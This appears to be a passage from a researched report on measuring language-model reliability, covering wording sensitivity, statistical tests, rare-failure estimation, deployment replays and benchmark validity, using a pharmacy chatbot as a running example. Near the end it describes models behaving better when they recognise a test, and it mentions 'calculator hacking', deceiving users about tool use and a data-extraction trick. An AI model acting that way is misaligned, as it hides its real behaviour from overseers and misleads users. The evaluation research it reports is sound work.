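The experiment settles a good part of the dispute by showing that rigid scoring produced much of the huge variation in accuracy and rankings on multiple-choice benchmarks. Anyone who reads that a template moved a score by sixty points should therefore check how the researchers marked the answers. But the experiment does not show that a model's answers stay the same when the wording changes. The averages were steady at least partly because losses and gains cancelled, as in the ten-question example. Faghih and Thakur and their colleagues also accepted equivalent forms of an answer as correct, and they still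 found many flips.

Hua and colleagues varied the prompt template and left the question alone, whereas Faghih and colleagues reworded the question. The pharmacy chain can keep its template fixed, but its customers will word the same question in different ways.

Whether a formatting failure is only an artefact also depends on the product. If another program has to read the answer, as with the part-of-speech tags, the failure is real, because rigid scoring treats the answer as the product would. Wording also affects the verdicts of model judges. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports low agreement between judges' verdicts when researchers reworded the grading instructions, although human annotators had rated the versions as largely equivalent. Hua and colleagues kept their judge's instructions almost the same throughout, which helps to keep verdicts consistent, but other instructions might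 have produced different verdicts.

### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Hua, Faghih, Thakur and their colleagues all ran their models at temperature 0 or its equivalent and treated the remaining variation as an effect of wording. The Feynman test showed that this setting does not remove all chance variation, so some of the flips may be due to chance.

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) compared how much accuracy varies between prompts and between repeated runs in models that answer questions about images. Across 61 prompts, accuracy moved by up to 15%. When the researchers ran open models three times on one benchmark, the standard deviation between runs was below 0.3 points, so chance explains little of the movement in average accuracy. Rewording does not explain all of it either, because some of the prompts, such as one that tells the model to act as a careless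 student, are not rewordings.

To check whether wording affects the answers to a single question, a tester can run each wording repeatedly and apply a *permutation test*. Suppose the chatbot gives the correct dose in 18 of 20 runs with one wording and in 13 of 20 with another. Software pools the 40 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 20 thousands of times, and records the difference in correct answers each time. If the wording has no effect, the real difference should look like one of these random ones. About 13% of random splits produce a gap of five or more, so the evidence that wording matters is weak, even though the success rates are 90% and 65%. With the same rates and 40 runs of each wording, the figure falls to about 1.4%, which makes chance a much less plausible explanation.

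Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, extend the idea to free text that nobody has marked as right or wrong. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k to the reworded one.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar the answers are to each other. The similarities among the original answers form one distribution, P₀. The similarities between original answers and reworded ones form another, P₁.
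3. Calculate the distance T between P₀ and P₁, which is zero if the two are identical.
4. Shuffle the 2k answers between the two groups B times and recalculate T each time. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a T at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

If nine of 999 shuffles give a T at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. Shuffling reuses the answers already collected, so it requires no further model runs. The test's weak point is its measure of similarity. The software may score two answers as very similar when they are identical except that one has "4 grams" and the other "8 grams", and the test could miss the difference. False alarms are also likely when a company tests many rewordings. At the usual 5% threshold, 500 rewordings with no effect would produce about 25 significant results, so testers need a stricter threshold for large batches.

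### A proposed mechanism

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the cause inside the model. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. In the language model Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. By contrast, in an image classifier that Liu and Chu examined, pictures of the same kind of object drew closer together over most of the network.

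To connect this distance with the model's output, they take two prompts with hidden states h₀ and h₁, and write Δh for the difference between them. Let π be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the difference is small, the change in the logarithm of π is approximately

Δ log π ≈ ∇ log π · Δh,

where the gradient, ∇ log π, measures how quickly log π changes as the hidden state changes. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then sets a ceiling on the change:

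|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π‖ × ‖Δh‖.

The double bars stand for length. Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.02. If the hidden states are 5 apart, log π can change by at most 0.1, which changes the probability by about 10%. If they are 70 apart, the limit is 1.4, which changes the probability by a factor of about four. A token with a 20% chance under one wording could then have a chance anywhere from 5% to 81% under another.

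A high ceiling allows a large change but does not produce one. The approximation is also meant for small differences, and a distance of 70 may be too large for it. Liu and Chu also found that, within each family of models, those with a higher average ceiling scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When they forced the hidden states of two prompts to match at one layer, sensitivity fell. This is partly to be expected, because matching the states removes much of the difference that later layers would work on. The mechanism is plausible, but all their models had at most four billion parameters, and some were GPT-2 models from 2019. Evidence for it in today's far larger models is still missing.

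Liu and Chu also found that, in a 4-billion-parameter model, typing errors shifted the hidden states more than stray spaces and punctuation did, and synonyms shifted them less than either. They attribute this to tokenization, because misspelling a word splits it into different tokens.

They also found that, in most of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the correct token's score than the question did. This does not mean that templates change a model's answers more than questions do, because a template that raised every token's score by the same amount would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

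### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are old or small by the standards of late 2026. There are few results on newer models, and those results depend heavily on the task.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports the steadiest results. Ku put 1,037 questions from the entrance test for US law schools to eight models that reason before answering, using three prompts. One asked for the answer, another gave the model an expert role and a method to follow, and the third required a single-letter answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. An equivalence test confirmed that each model's scores agreed to within two percentage points.

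When scores are this high, a stable average limits how many answers can have changed between right and wrong. GPT-5 got 1.2% of questions wrong with the first prompt and 1.4% with the second, so at most 2.6% of its answers can have changed in this way. But Ku varied only the instructions, and the questions were easy for these models. For two small models that scored around 60%, the differences between prompts were not significant, but the test could not show that the scores were equivalent.

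Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, found much larger effects on a simple task. They told models to answer short questions in exactly N words, varied the wording of that instruction, and used a program to count the words in each answer. The main results cover eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the latter with its reasoning switched off.

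| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

Chance explains little of the difference, because a second run of the standard instruction gave 49.2%. The second row shows that the models did not simply struggle with negatives. In a separate comparison of nine models, a positive instruction that put the number at the end of the sentence did 18 points worse than the standard one. Ambiguity is also a poor explanation. All five human annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, but the models followed it 12 points less often than the standard wording.

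A program counts the words, so no judge has to interpret the answers, which matters for the dispute over scoring. The program is strict in that it counts headings and introductory phrases as part of the answer. But it applies the same rule to every wording, and a customer who needed exactly eight words would also object to a heading. Changing the wording also changed the rankings. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the standard instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N".

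The effect shrank when the requirement was looser. When six of the models were allowed to answer in 8 to 12 words, they succeeded 89.4% of the time with the standard wording and 80.6% with an "avoid" wording. When the models had to produce JSON, a strict data format, the "avoid" wording did best, with 20.6% against 13.1%. Testers therefore have to try several wordings, because they can't tell from the grammar of an instruction which one will cause trouble.

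*AlienBench* (2026), which includes the newest models, measures creativity rather than correctness. It scores the novelty of the creatures that models imagine in response to six wordings of one task. Claude Opus 5.5's average ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across the wordings, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Opus 5.5 scored higher on four wordings and Astra on two. Each average comes from only ten responses, and some wordings add ideas, such as that the creature "evolved" on its planet, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of wording.

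Two other studies reworded their prompts to check their own results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which examines how models make decisions, found no statistically reliable shift in the average behaviour of four models when another model reworded 262 prompts. It did not rule out an effect from other rewordings. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether work tasks were exposed to automation. When another model reworded the instructions in three ways, Gemini gave the same label as before to 84% to 89% of 1,000 tasks. On a finer scale, 96% to 98% of the new labels were within one step of the original, so many of the changed labels probably involved borderline cases. The study did not repeat the original instructions, so it is unclear how many labels would have changed without rewording.

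None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on reworded questions about medicines, so the pharmacy chain has no published figure to use. It can produce its own by writing five to ten rewordings of each important question, including some with typing errors, and running each rewording and the original several times. It should record how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as well as the average score, and have a pharmacist read the answers that changed.

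## What a limited sample of prompts can show about failure rates

Suppose the pharmacy's tester tries 3,000 questions and the chatbot answers every one safely. She has learned something about the questions she didn't try, but how much she has learned depends on where the 3,000 came from and how varied they were.

### A failure rate needs a pattern of use

A chatbot's failure rate depends on the mix of questions it receives. Suppose it gives unsafe answers to 0.1% of simple dose questions and 5% of questions about combining medicines. If one question in ten is about combinations, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. In winter, when customers take several cold remedies at once, three questions in ten might be about combinations. The failure rate would then be 1.57%, even though the chatbot had not changed.

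The mix of prompts that a product will meet in use, with their frequencies, is its *expected-use distribution*. Software engineers call it the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, make it part of their definition of reliability. Let π be the expected-use distribution, and let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be n tasks that come from it independently. I(x) is 1 if the model succeeds at task x and 0 if it fails. Reliability is the probability of completing all n tasks without a failure:

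R(n, π) = Pr(I(x₁) = 1 and I(x₂) = 1 and … and I(xₙ) = 1).

The failure rate, p, is the chance of failing a single task, so p = 1 − R(1, π) and R(n, π) = (1 − p)ⁿ. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure.

A task can be a whole conversation, as long as each conversation starts afresh. The formula does not suit products that remember earlier conversations or work through long series of steps with tools, because one failure can lead to others. It also treats all failures alike. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out, a system can be reliable but unsafe if its few failures are catastrophic, so the pharmacy chain would want a separate failure rate for overdoses.

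### The rule of three

If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can ask how high p would have to be for such a clean result to have only a 5% chance. She sets (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and takes natural logarithms of both sides:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but if it were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

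| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A tester who allows one failure therefore needs about 4,700 tests, not 3,000, to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. She has to decide beforehand how many tests to run and how many failures to allow, because someone who keeps adding tests until the result looks good will eventually approve some bad products. If engineers change the chatbot to fix a failure, she has to start the count again.

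The test can also reject good products. A chatbot that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks is ten times better than a requirement of 1 in 1,000, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests.

Measuring a very low failure rate takes even more tests than showing that it is below a limit. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 10 million runs.

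### An older argument about very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls. Such a system may be required to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They argued that statistical models of how software improves as engineers fix its faults would still require excessive testing. They also argued that running several separately written programs side by side would not avoid this testing, because experiments cannot show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

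Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They showed that a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same time again, unless there was already good reason to trust it. A standard formula that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include gives the same result for separate tasks. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, then after N clean tests the chance of completing the next m tasks without a failure is

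(N + 1) / (N + m + 1).

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next 3,000 uses will also produce no failures is 50%. The chance of no failures in a day with ten million uses is 0.03%.

Testing a chatbot is much cheaper than flying an aircraft. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) puts the cost of generating 11,250 answers and having a model grade them at about 95 cents. At that price, 300,000 answers would cost about $25, although large models that reason at length would cost much more to test. A pharmacist marking one answer a minute would need nearly three years to check all 300,000. The tester also has to find 300,000 realistic prompts that count as independent tests.

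### Why ten rewordings are not ten tests

If the tester reaches 3,000 prompts by writing ten rewordings of each of 300 questions, she can largely predict nine of the results for each question from the first. For example, the chatbot will probably get most of the ten rewordings of a question about a medicine's maximum dose right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it has learned the dose.

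Statisticians call such a group of related tests a *cluster*. Let m be the number of tests in each cluster, σ² the variance of a single result, and ρ the correlation between two results from the same cluster. The variance of the cluster's total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the tests were independent, the variance would be mσ². The factor in square brackets, called the *design effect*, is the amount by which clustering multiplies that variance. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative. With ten rewordings and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, and 3,000 / 8.2 is about 366. If all 3,000 answers are safe, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.8%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would give.

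Adding more rewordings of each question hardly improves the estimate of the failure rate. With 100 rewordings of each question, the tester would run 30,000 tests but get only about as much information as from 374 independent ones. She would learn far more from 3,000 different questions, each in one wording that a customer might use. Rewordings are still useful for checking whether a particular answer changes with the wording.

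The correlation of 0.8 is only an example. If every answer in a test is safe, the results don't vary, so the tester can't estimate the real correlation from them. She can use a correlation from an earlier test that did produce failures, or she can be cautious and count each question as one test, for a total of 300.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite work by Miller, at Anthropic, that widens the margins of error on benchmark scores to account for clusters of related questions. Their own method groups related subjects so results on one help estimate the failure rate on another. It then weights each subject by its share of expected use.

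### Running each prompt many times

Repeating the same prompt also produces a cluster of related results, so it is an inefficient way to estimate an overall failure rate. But it can reveal prompts that fail only sometimes. A prompt that gets an unsafe answer 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing all of three runs, an 8% chance of passing all of 50, and a 0.6% chance of passing all of 100.

Broadwater ran 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark, on four models. With three runs per prompt, the small models GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had safety scores of 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 runs per prompt, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. The estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs.

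*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), also by Broadwater, appears to describe the same study. The method, four models and preliminary failure rates are the same, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. They differ on some details, including whether failures became more common at higher temperatures and the number of prompts, which the second paper gives as about 225.

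The contrast between the scores and the failure rates is less impressive than it looks. Three runs and 100 runs of the same prompts should give the same average, apart from chance. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a response that neither helped with a harmful request nor clearly refused it earned half a point in the shorter test but counted as a full failure in the longer one. Under the half-point rule, Gemma's results from 100 runs would still score only about 0.88, so something else probably differed between the two stages. The second paper reports that even with three runs per prompt, three of the models failed 7% to 11% of the time and the fourth failed 31.9% of the time.

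The failure rates also depended heavily on the definition of failure. When only harmful answers counted, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%. Adding unclear refusals raised Gemma's rate to 19.5% but GPT-OSS's to only 1.7%. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent answers, which a company might consider a nuisance rather than a danger.

Repeated runs are informative only if they are separate draws from the model. Broadwater treats them as independent but warns that conditions on the server could make runs fail together. Fifty runs also provide little information about very rare failures, because a prompt that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of passing all 50.

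### Concentrating on prompts that are likely to fail

If most failures come from a few kinds of prompt, a tester can use *importance sampling*, which means testing those kinds more often and then correcting for the extra tests. Suppose questions about children make up 1% of expected use, and the tester makes them half of her 1,000 tests. The chatbot fails 20 of those 500 tests and none of the others. Each failure counts as 0.01/0.5, or one-fiftieth, of a failure because she tested such questions 50 times as often as customers are expected to ask them. Her estimate of the overall failure rate is 20 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.04%.

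She already knew which questions to suspect. Kim and colleagues tested a method for finding them automatically. They took nine school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Failures often clustered around a single value. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had trouble with a problem about sugar and water when the ratio included the number 1, apparently because it began converting cups into teaspoons. Their method has four steps:

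1. Test a sample in which every name and number is equally likely.
2. Find the values that appear most often among the failures, and make them more likely in the next sample.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds.
4. Mix in some of the original, even sample, so that no kind of input disappears, and weight each failure by how likely the input was originally divided by how likely the method made it.

For one problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this gave an equally precise estimate with 156 times fewer runs. That was by far the largest gain. The next best combination of model and problem needed about 17 times fewer runs, and some gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues also counted an input as a failure only if the majority vote of several answers was wrong. For the 156-fold gain, each vote combined 16 answers. With eight answers per vote, the gain was about threefold, and with four it almost vanished.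 Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the consistent ones, which are easier to find. A pharmacy customer usually gets only one answer, so occasional errors matter too.

The method assumes that failures cluster around features the tester can list and vary. This assumption suits templated mathematics problems better than customers' free text. The method also requires knowing how common each kind of input is in real use, because errors in those frequencies carry over into the estimated failure rate.

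In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of rare failures in stages. They studied answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves, which waste computing power. Their software generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the longest answers, and looks for similar prompts whose answers are at least as long. It repeats this until it reaches the length that counts as a failure, then multiplies the proportions from each stage to estimate the failure rate. If three stages each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the last group exceeds the limit, the failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They applied the method to ten open models and, for overlong answers, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 test runs.

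This works only if failure is a matter of degree, so that the software can measure how close it is to a failure. An answer's length increases gradually, but a chatbot can go from giving a correct dose to giving a fatal one with no intermediate errors. The prompts are also random strings of tokens from another model's vocabulary, unlike anything a customer would type. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their probabilities as estimates of how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

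### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A model judge can mark 300,000 answers far faster than a pharmacist, but when failures are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the unsafe answers it catches. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If 1% of the chatbot's answers are unsafe, the judge will flag 0.9% of all answers correctly and 1.98% wrongly. The apparent failure rate will be 2.88%, and more than two-thirds of the flags will be false alarms.

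Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this by having people label a small set of answers that the judge also marks. Let t be the share of bad answers that the judge catches and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. If the highest acceptable failure rate is α, the judge should flag

α′ = f + (t − f)α

of the answers when the product is exactly at that limit. For the pharmacy's judge and a limit of 1%, α′ is 2.88%. The tester can't simply approve any chatbot with fewer flags than that, because t and f are only estimates. Feng and colleagues lower the threshold to

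c = α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α²t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀],

where N is the number of answers that only the judge has marked, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of bad and good answers that people have labelled. The three terms under the square root allow for chance in the large sample, in the estimate of t and in the estimate of f. The 1.645 limits the risk of approving a product at the limit to about 5%.

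With 10,000 answers for the judge, 50 bad answers and 500 good ones, c is 1.8%. Even a flawless chatbot would probably fail this test, because the judge would mistakenly flag about 2% of the chatbot's answers. The uncertainty about f is by far the largest of the three terms, so adding more answers that only the judge has marked would barely help.

Feng and colleagues also work out when using a judge is better than relying on the human labels alone. By their formula, this judge would help when the failure rate and the limit are both about 25%, but not when they are about 1%. A judge that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of good answers would help at 1% too. Their simulations used a limit of 25%, and they caution that their approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare. The correction is therefore more useful for common faults, such as rudeness or missing advice, than for rare ones, such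 as dangerous doses.

It also relies on the judge making mistakes at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the rest. If people label mostly short, simple answers, the estimates of t and f may be wrong for long ones. The company would have to estimate both rates again whenever it changed the judge's instructions.

### Guaranteed bounds for a single prompt

For some models, software can calculate how likely a bad answer is instead of waiting for one to appear. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores a model's possible answers as a branching tree. Each branch adds a token, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the text so far. The software repeatedly takes the most probable path it has not yet processed. If the text is unfinished, the software gets the probabilities of every next token from the model. If the answer is complete, the software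 uses a fixed rule to check whether it is acceptable.

At any point in the search, each possible answer has been found acceptable, found unacceptable, or not yet explored. Suppose these groups have total probabilities of 70%, 12%, and 18%. The chance of an acceptable answer is then between 70%, if none of the unexplored answers are acceptable, and 88%, if all of them are. This range follows from the model's own probabilities, unlike a statistical estimate with a 5% chance of being wrong, and it narrows as the search continues.

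Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on prompts that might lead to toxic text, insecure computer code or leaked email addresses, using 300 prompts for each task. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of producing such output. On one model, their method, BEAVER, identified 155 risky prompts for insecure code, compared with 130 for a method based on random sampling. The gap was larger for toxic text, where BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many, depending on the model. Checking a prompt took about two minutes.

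A tester can also estimate what share of a whole distribution of prompts is risky by applying BEAVER to a random sample. Wadhwa and colleagues found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their email distribution were risky for each of the five models. Those prompts included instructions designed to make the models misbehave, so the figure can't be used to predict the share for ordinary customers' prompts.

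BEAVER's main drawback is that it needs the probability of every possible next token, which companies that offer a model as an online service rarely provide. The pharmacy chain could use it on an open model but probably not on a commercial one. The guarantee also covers only what the rule checks, and the experiments limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens, roughly ten or twenty words, because the tree grows very quickly with length.

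### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A company may want to know about failures too rare to appear in its tests at all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt that has never produced a bad answer still has some probability of doing so. If n prompts have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

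1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probability of failure, and a larger set of prompts is likely to contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that this highest probability grows in a fairly regular way as prompts are added. If it is written as 10 to the power −k, then k shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

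For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer (k = 6), and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (k = 4). Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies k by two-thirds, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is a k of 2.67, or about 1 in 470. For 100,000 prompts it is 1.78, or about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p), fit a line to the ten highest values in the test, and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

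The researchers tested this method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using older Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for telling a one-in-a-million risk from a 1% risk, but much less so for deciding whether a risk is 1% or 5%. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average prompt.

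To save time, most of the experiments calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled each prompt 100 or more times and looked for a telltale keyword. There, the method correctly predicted three-quarters of the time whether more than half the answers to the worst prompt would contain the keyword.

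The forecast assumes that the pattern in the ten worst prompts continues beyond the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasting from 1,000 tests to ten million uses a day would go well beyond their evidence. They also drew the prompts for the test and the simulated use from the same source.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related forecast from 309 harmful requests, each with 25 paraphrases. The researchers randomly put 30% of the 7,725 prompts in a test set and had the rest represent later use. If they split individual paraphrases rather than whole requests, almost every request appeared in both sets. Success would then show that the method can predict failures on new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting failures on new requests.

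### When test prompts differ from real ones

Almost every estimate so far depends on test prompts that resemble real ones, or on weights that correct for the difference. BEAVER's bound for a single prompt is an exception, but it does not measure how often that prompt will occur. If the tester writes 3,000 neatly worded questions about adults and finds no failures, she gets an upper bound on the failure rate only for questions of that kind.

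A developer with an existing product can take test prompts from past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026) tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that users had allowed the company to use. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A model judge counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. After each release, the researchers applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model.

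When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which covers only some of the categories, was right 54% of the time on the same comparison. Across all categories, the replays were right 84% of the time.

The replays were less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories and no more accurate overall. But they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The largest error concerned a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

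Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and from an earlier one to separate errors caused by changes in what users asked from errors caused by differences between the simulation and the real product. Most of the worst errors came from differences between the simulation and the product, especially where the model used tools. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week under the same model, often by more than they changed when a new model arrived, so the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations.

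These results come from one company replacing one general chatbot with a similar one. They exclude business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that connects to the model directly. The same judge was used before and after release, so if it overlooked some kind of failure, the forecast and the measured rate could agree while both were too low. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has started using replays to supplement targeted tests and red teaming.

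The pharmacy chain has no past conversations with its chatbot, so it could start with questions customers have emailed to its staff, or run a small trial in a few branches. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found the forecasts weaker but still informative. All of these sources have gaps. People may ask a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to ask a pharmacist, and customers who volunteer for a trial may be younger or more patient than the rest.

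After release, users also learn which wordings work, bring new kinds of problem once they trust the product, and sometimes try to get around its restrictions. A tester can prepare for some of this by estimating a separate failure rate for each kind of question and recalculating the overall rate for several possible mixes, as in the winter example. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat the mix as uncertain, which produces a range of failure rates instead of a single figure. But no set of weights can account for a kind of question that was missing from the test.

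### Models that recognise a test

Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes change their behaviour when they infer that someone is evaluating them, so even perfectly chosen questions can give misleading results. Invented names, unusually neat scenarios and obviously provocative requests can all reveal that a prompt is a test.

Suppose a model classifies 90% of test conversations as tests and never fails in them, but fails in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real. Its failure rate in testing will be about 0.1%. If it almost never classifies real conversations as tests, its failure rate after release will be close to 1%, ten times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to the rate after release.

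Real conversations contain fewer of these clues. In the OpenAI study, the model showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the replays as in real use, and far more often in traditional tests. This makes the replays more trustworthy, although researchers can count only the signs they can detect. After release, a company can look for a remaining difference by using the same judge on a sample of real conversations and comparing the failure rate with the one from its tests.

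## What benchmark scores leave out and qualitative evaluation can add

With a good sample of questions, the pharmacy's tester can estimate the chatbot's failure rate and put a margin of error around it. That margin accounts only for chance in the sampling, so if her test measures the wrong thing, the chatbot can score well and still give customers poor advice.

### Precise scores for the wrong quality

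A *construct* is the quality a test is meant to measure, such as the safety of a model's advice about medicines. *Construct validity* is how well the test measures it.

Suppose the chatbot answers 2,000 multiple-choice questions from a licensing exam for pharmacists and gets 90% right. The 95% margin of error is about 1.3 points, and four times as many questions would halve it. But an exam question usually states the patient's age, illnesses and other medicines. A customer with a headache leaves most of this out, and a good pharmacist asks for it. The exam doesn't test whether the chatbot would ask. The score may therefore be a poor measure of how safely the chatbot advises customers, and more questions of the same kind would make it more precise without fixing this problem.

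*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately but was detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs in its training data showed a drain. When researchers removed all the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%. The model therefore worked best on patients who had less need of it because they had already been diagnosed.

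Sometimes the problem is the choice of what to predict. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a study of an algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care. Its users treated cost as a measure of how ill the patients were. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, and predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this disparity.

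A tester can check construct validity by removing a suspected shortcut and seeing whether the score collapses, as it did without the drains. She can also compare the score with a measure closer to the goal. If exam results are a good guide to safe advice, chatbots with higher marks should do better in conversations that pharmacists observe.

### Evidence about benchmarks in general

Eriksson and her colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre started from well-cited papers critical of benchmarks, then followed those papers' references and the later works that cited them. They collected about 100 works from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and sorted the criticisms into nine overlapping problems.

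| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor data and documentation | The chest drains in the X-rays |
| Weak construct validity | Four tests of fairness left terms such as "stereotype" undefined |
| Neglect of social context | The clinical tasks that doctors most wanted help with had no benchmark |
| Narrow scope | Most tests use text, safety tests are almost all in English, and testers often run them only once |
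| Commercial pressure | Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors |
| Gaming and leaked questions | In 2023, GPT-4 could often solve easy programming problems from before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones |
| Reputation through citation | A benchmark can become standard because a popular model came out with it |
| Saturation | Models reach such high scores that the test no longer tells them apart |
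| Unknown dangers | Telling ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever made it print some of its training data |

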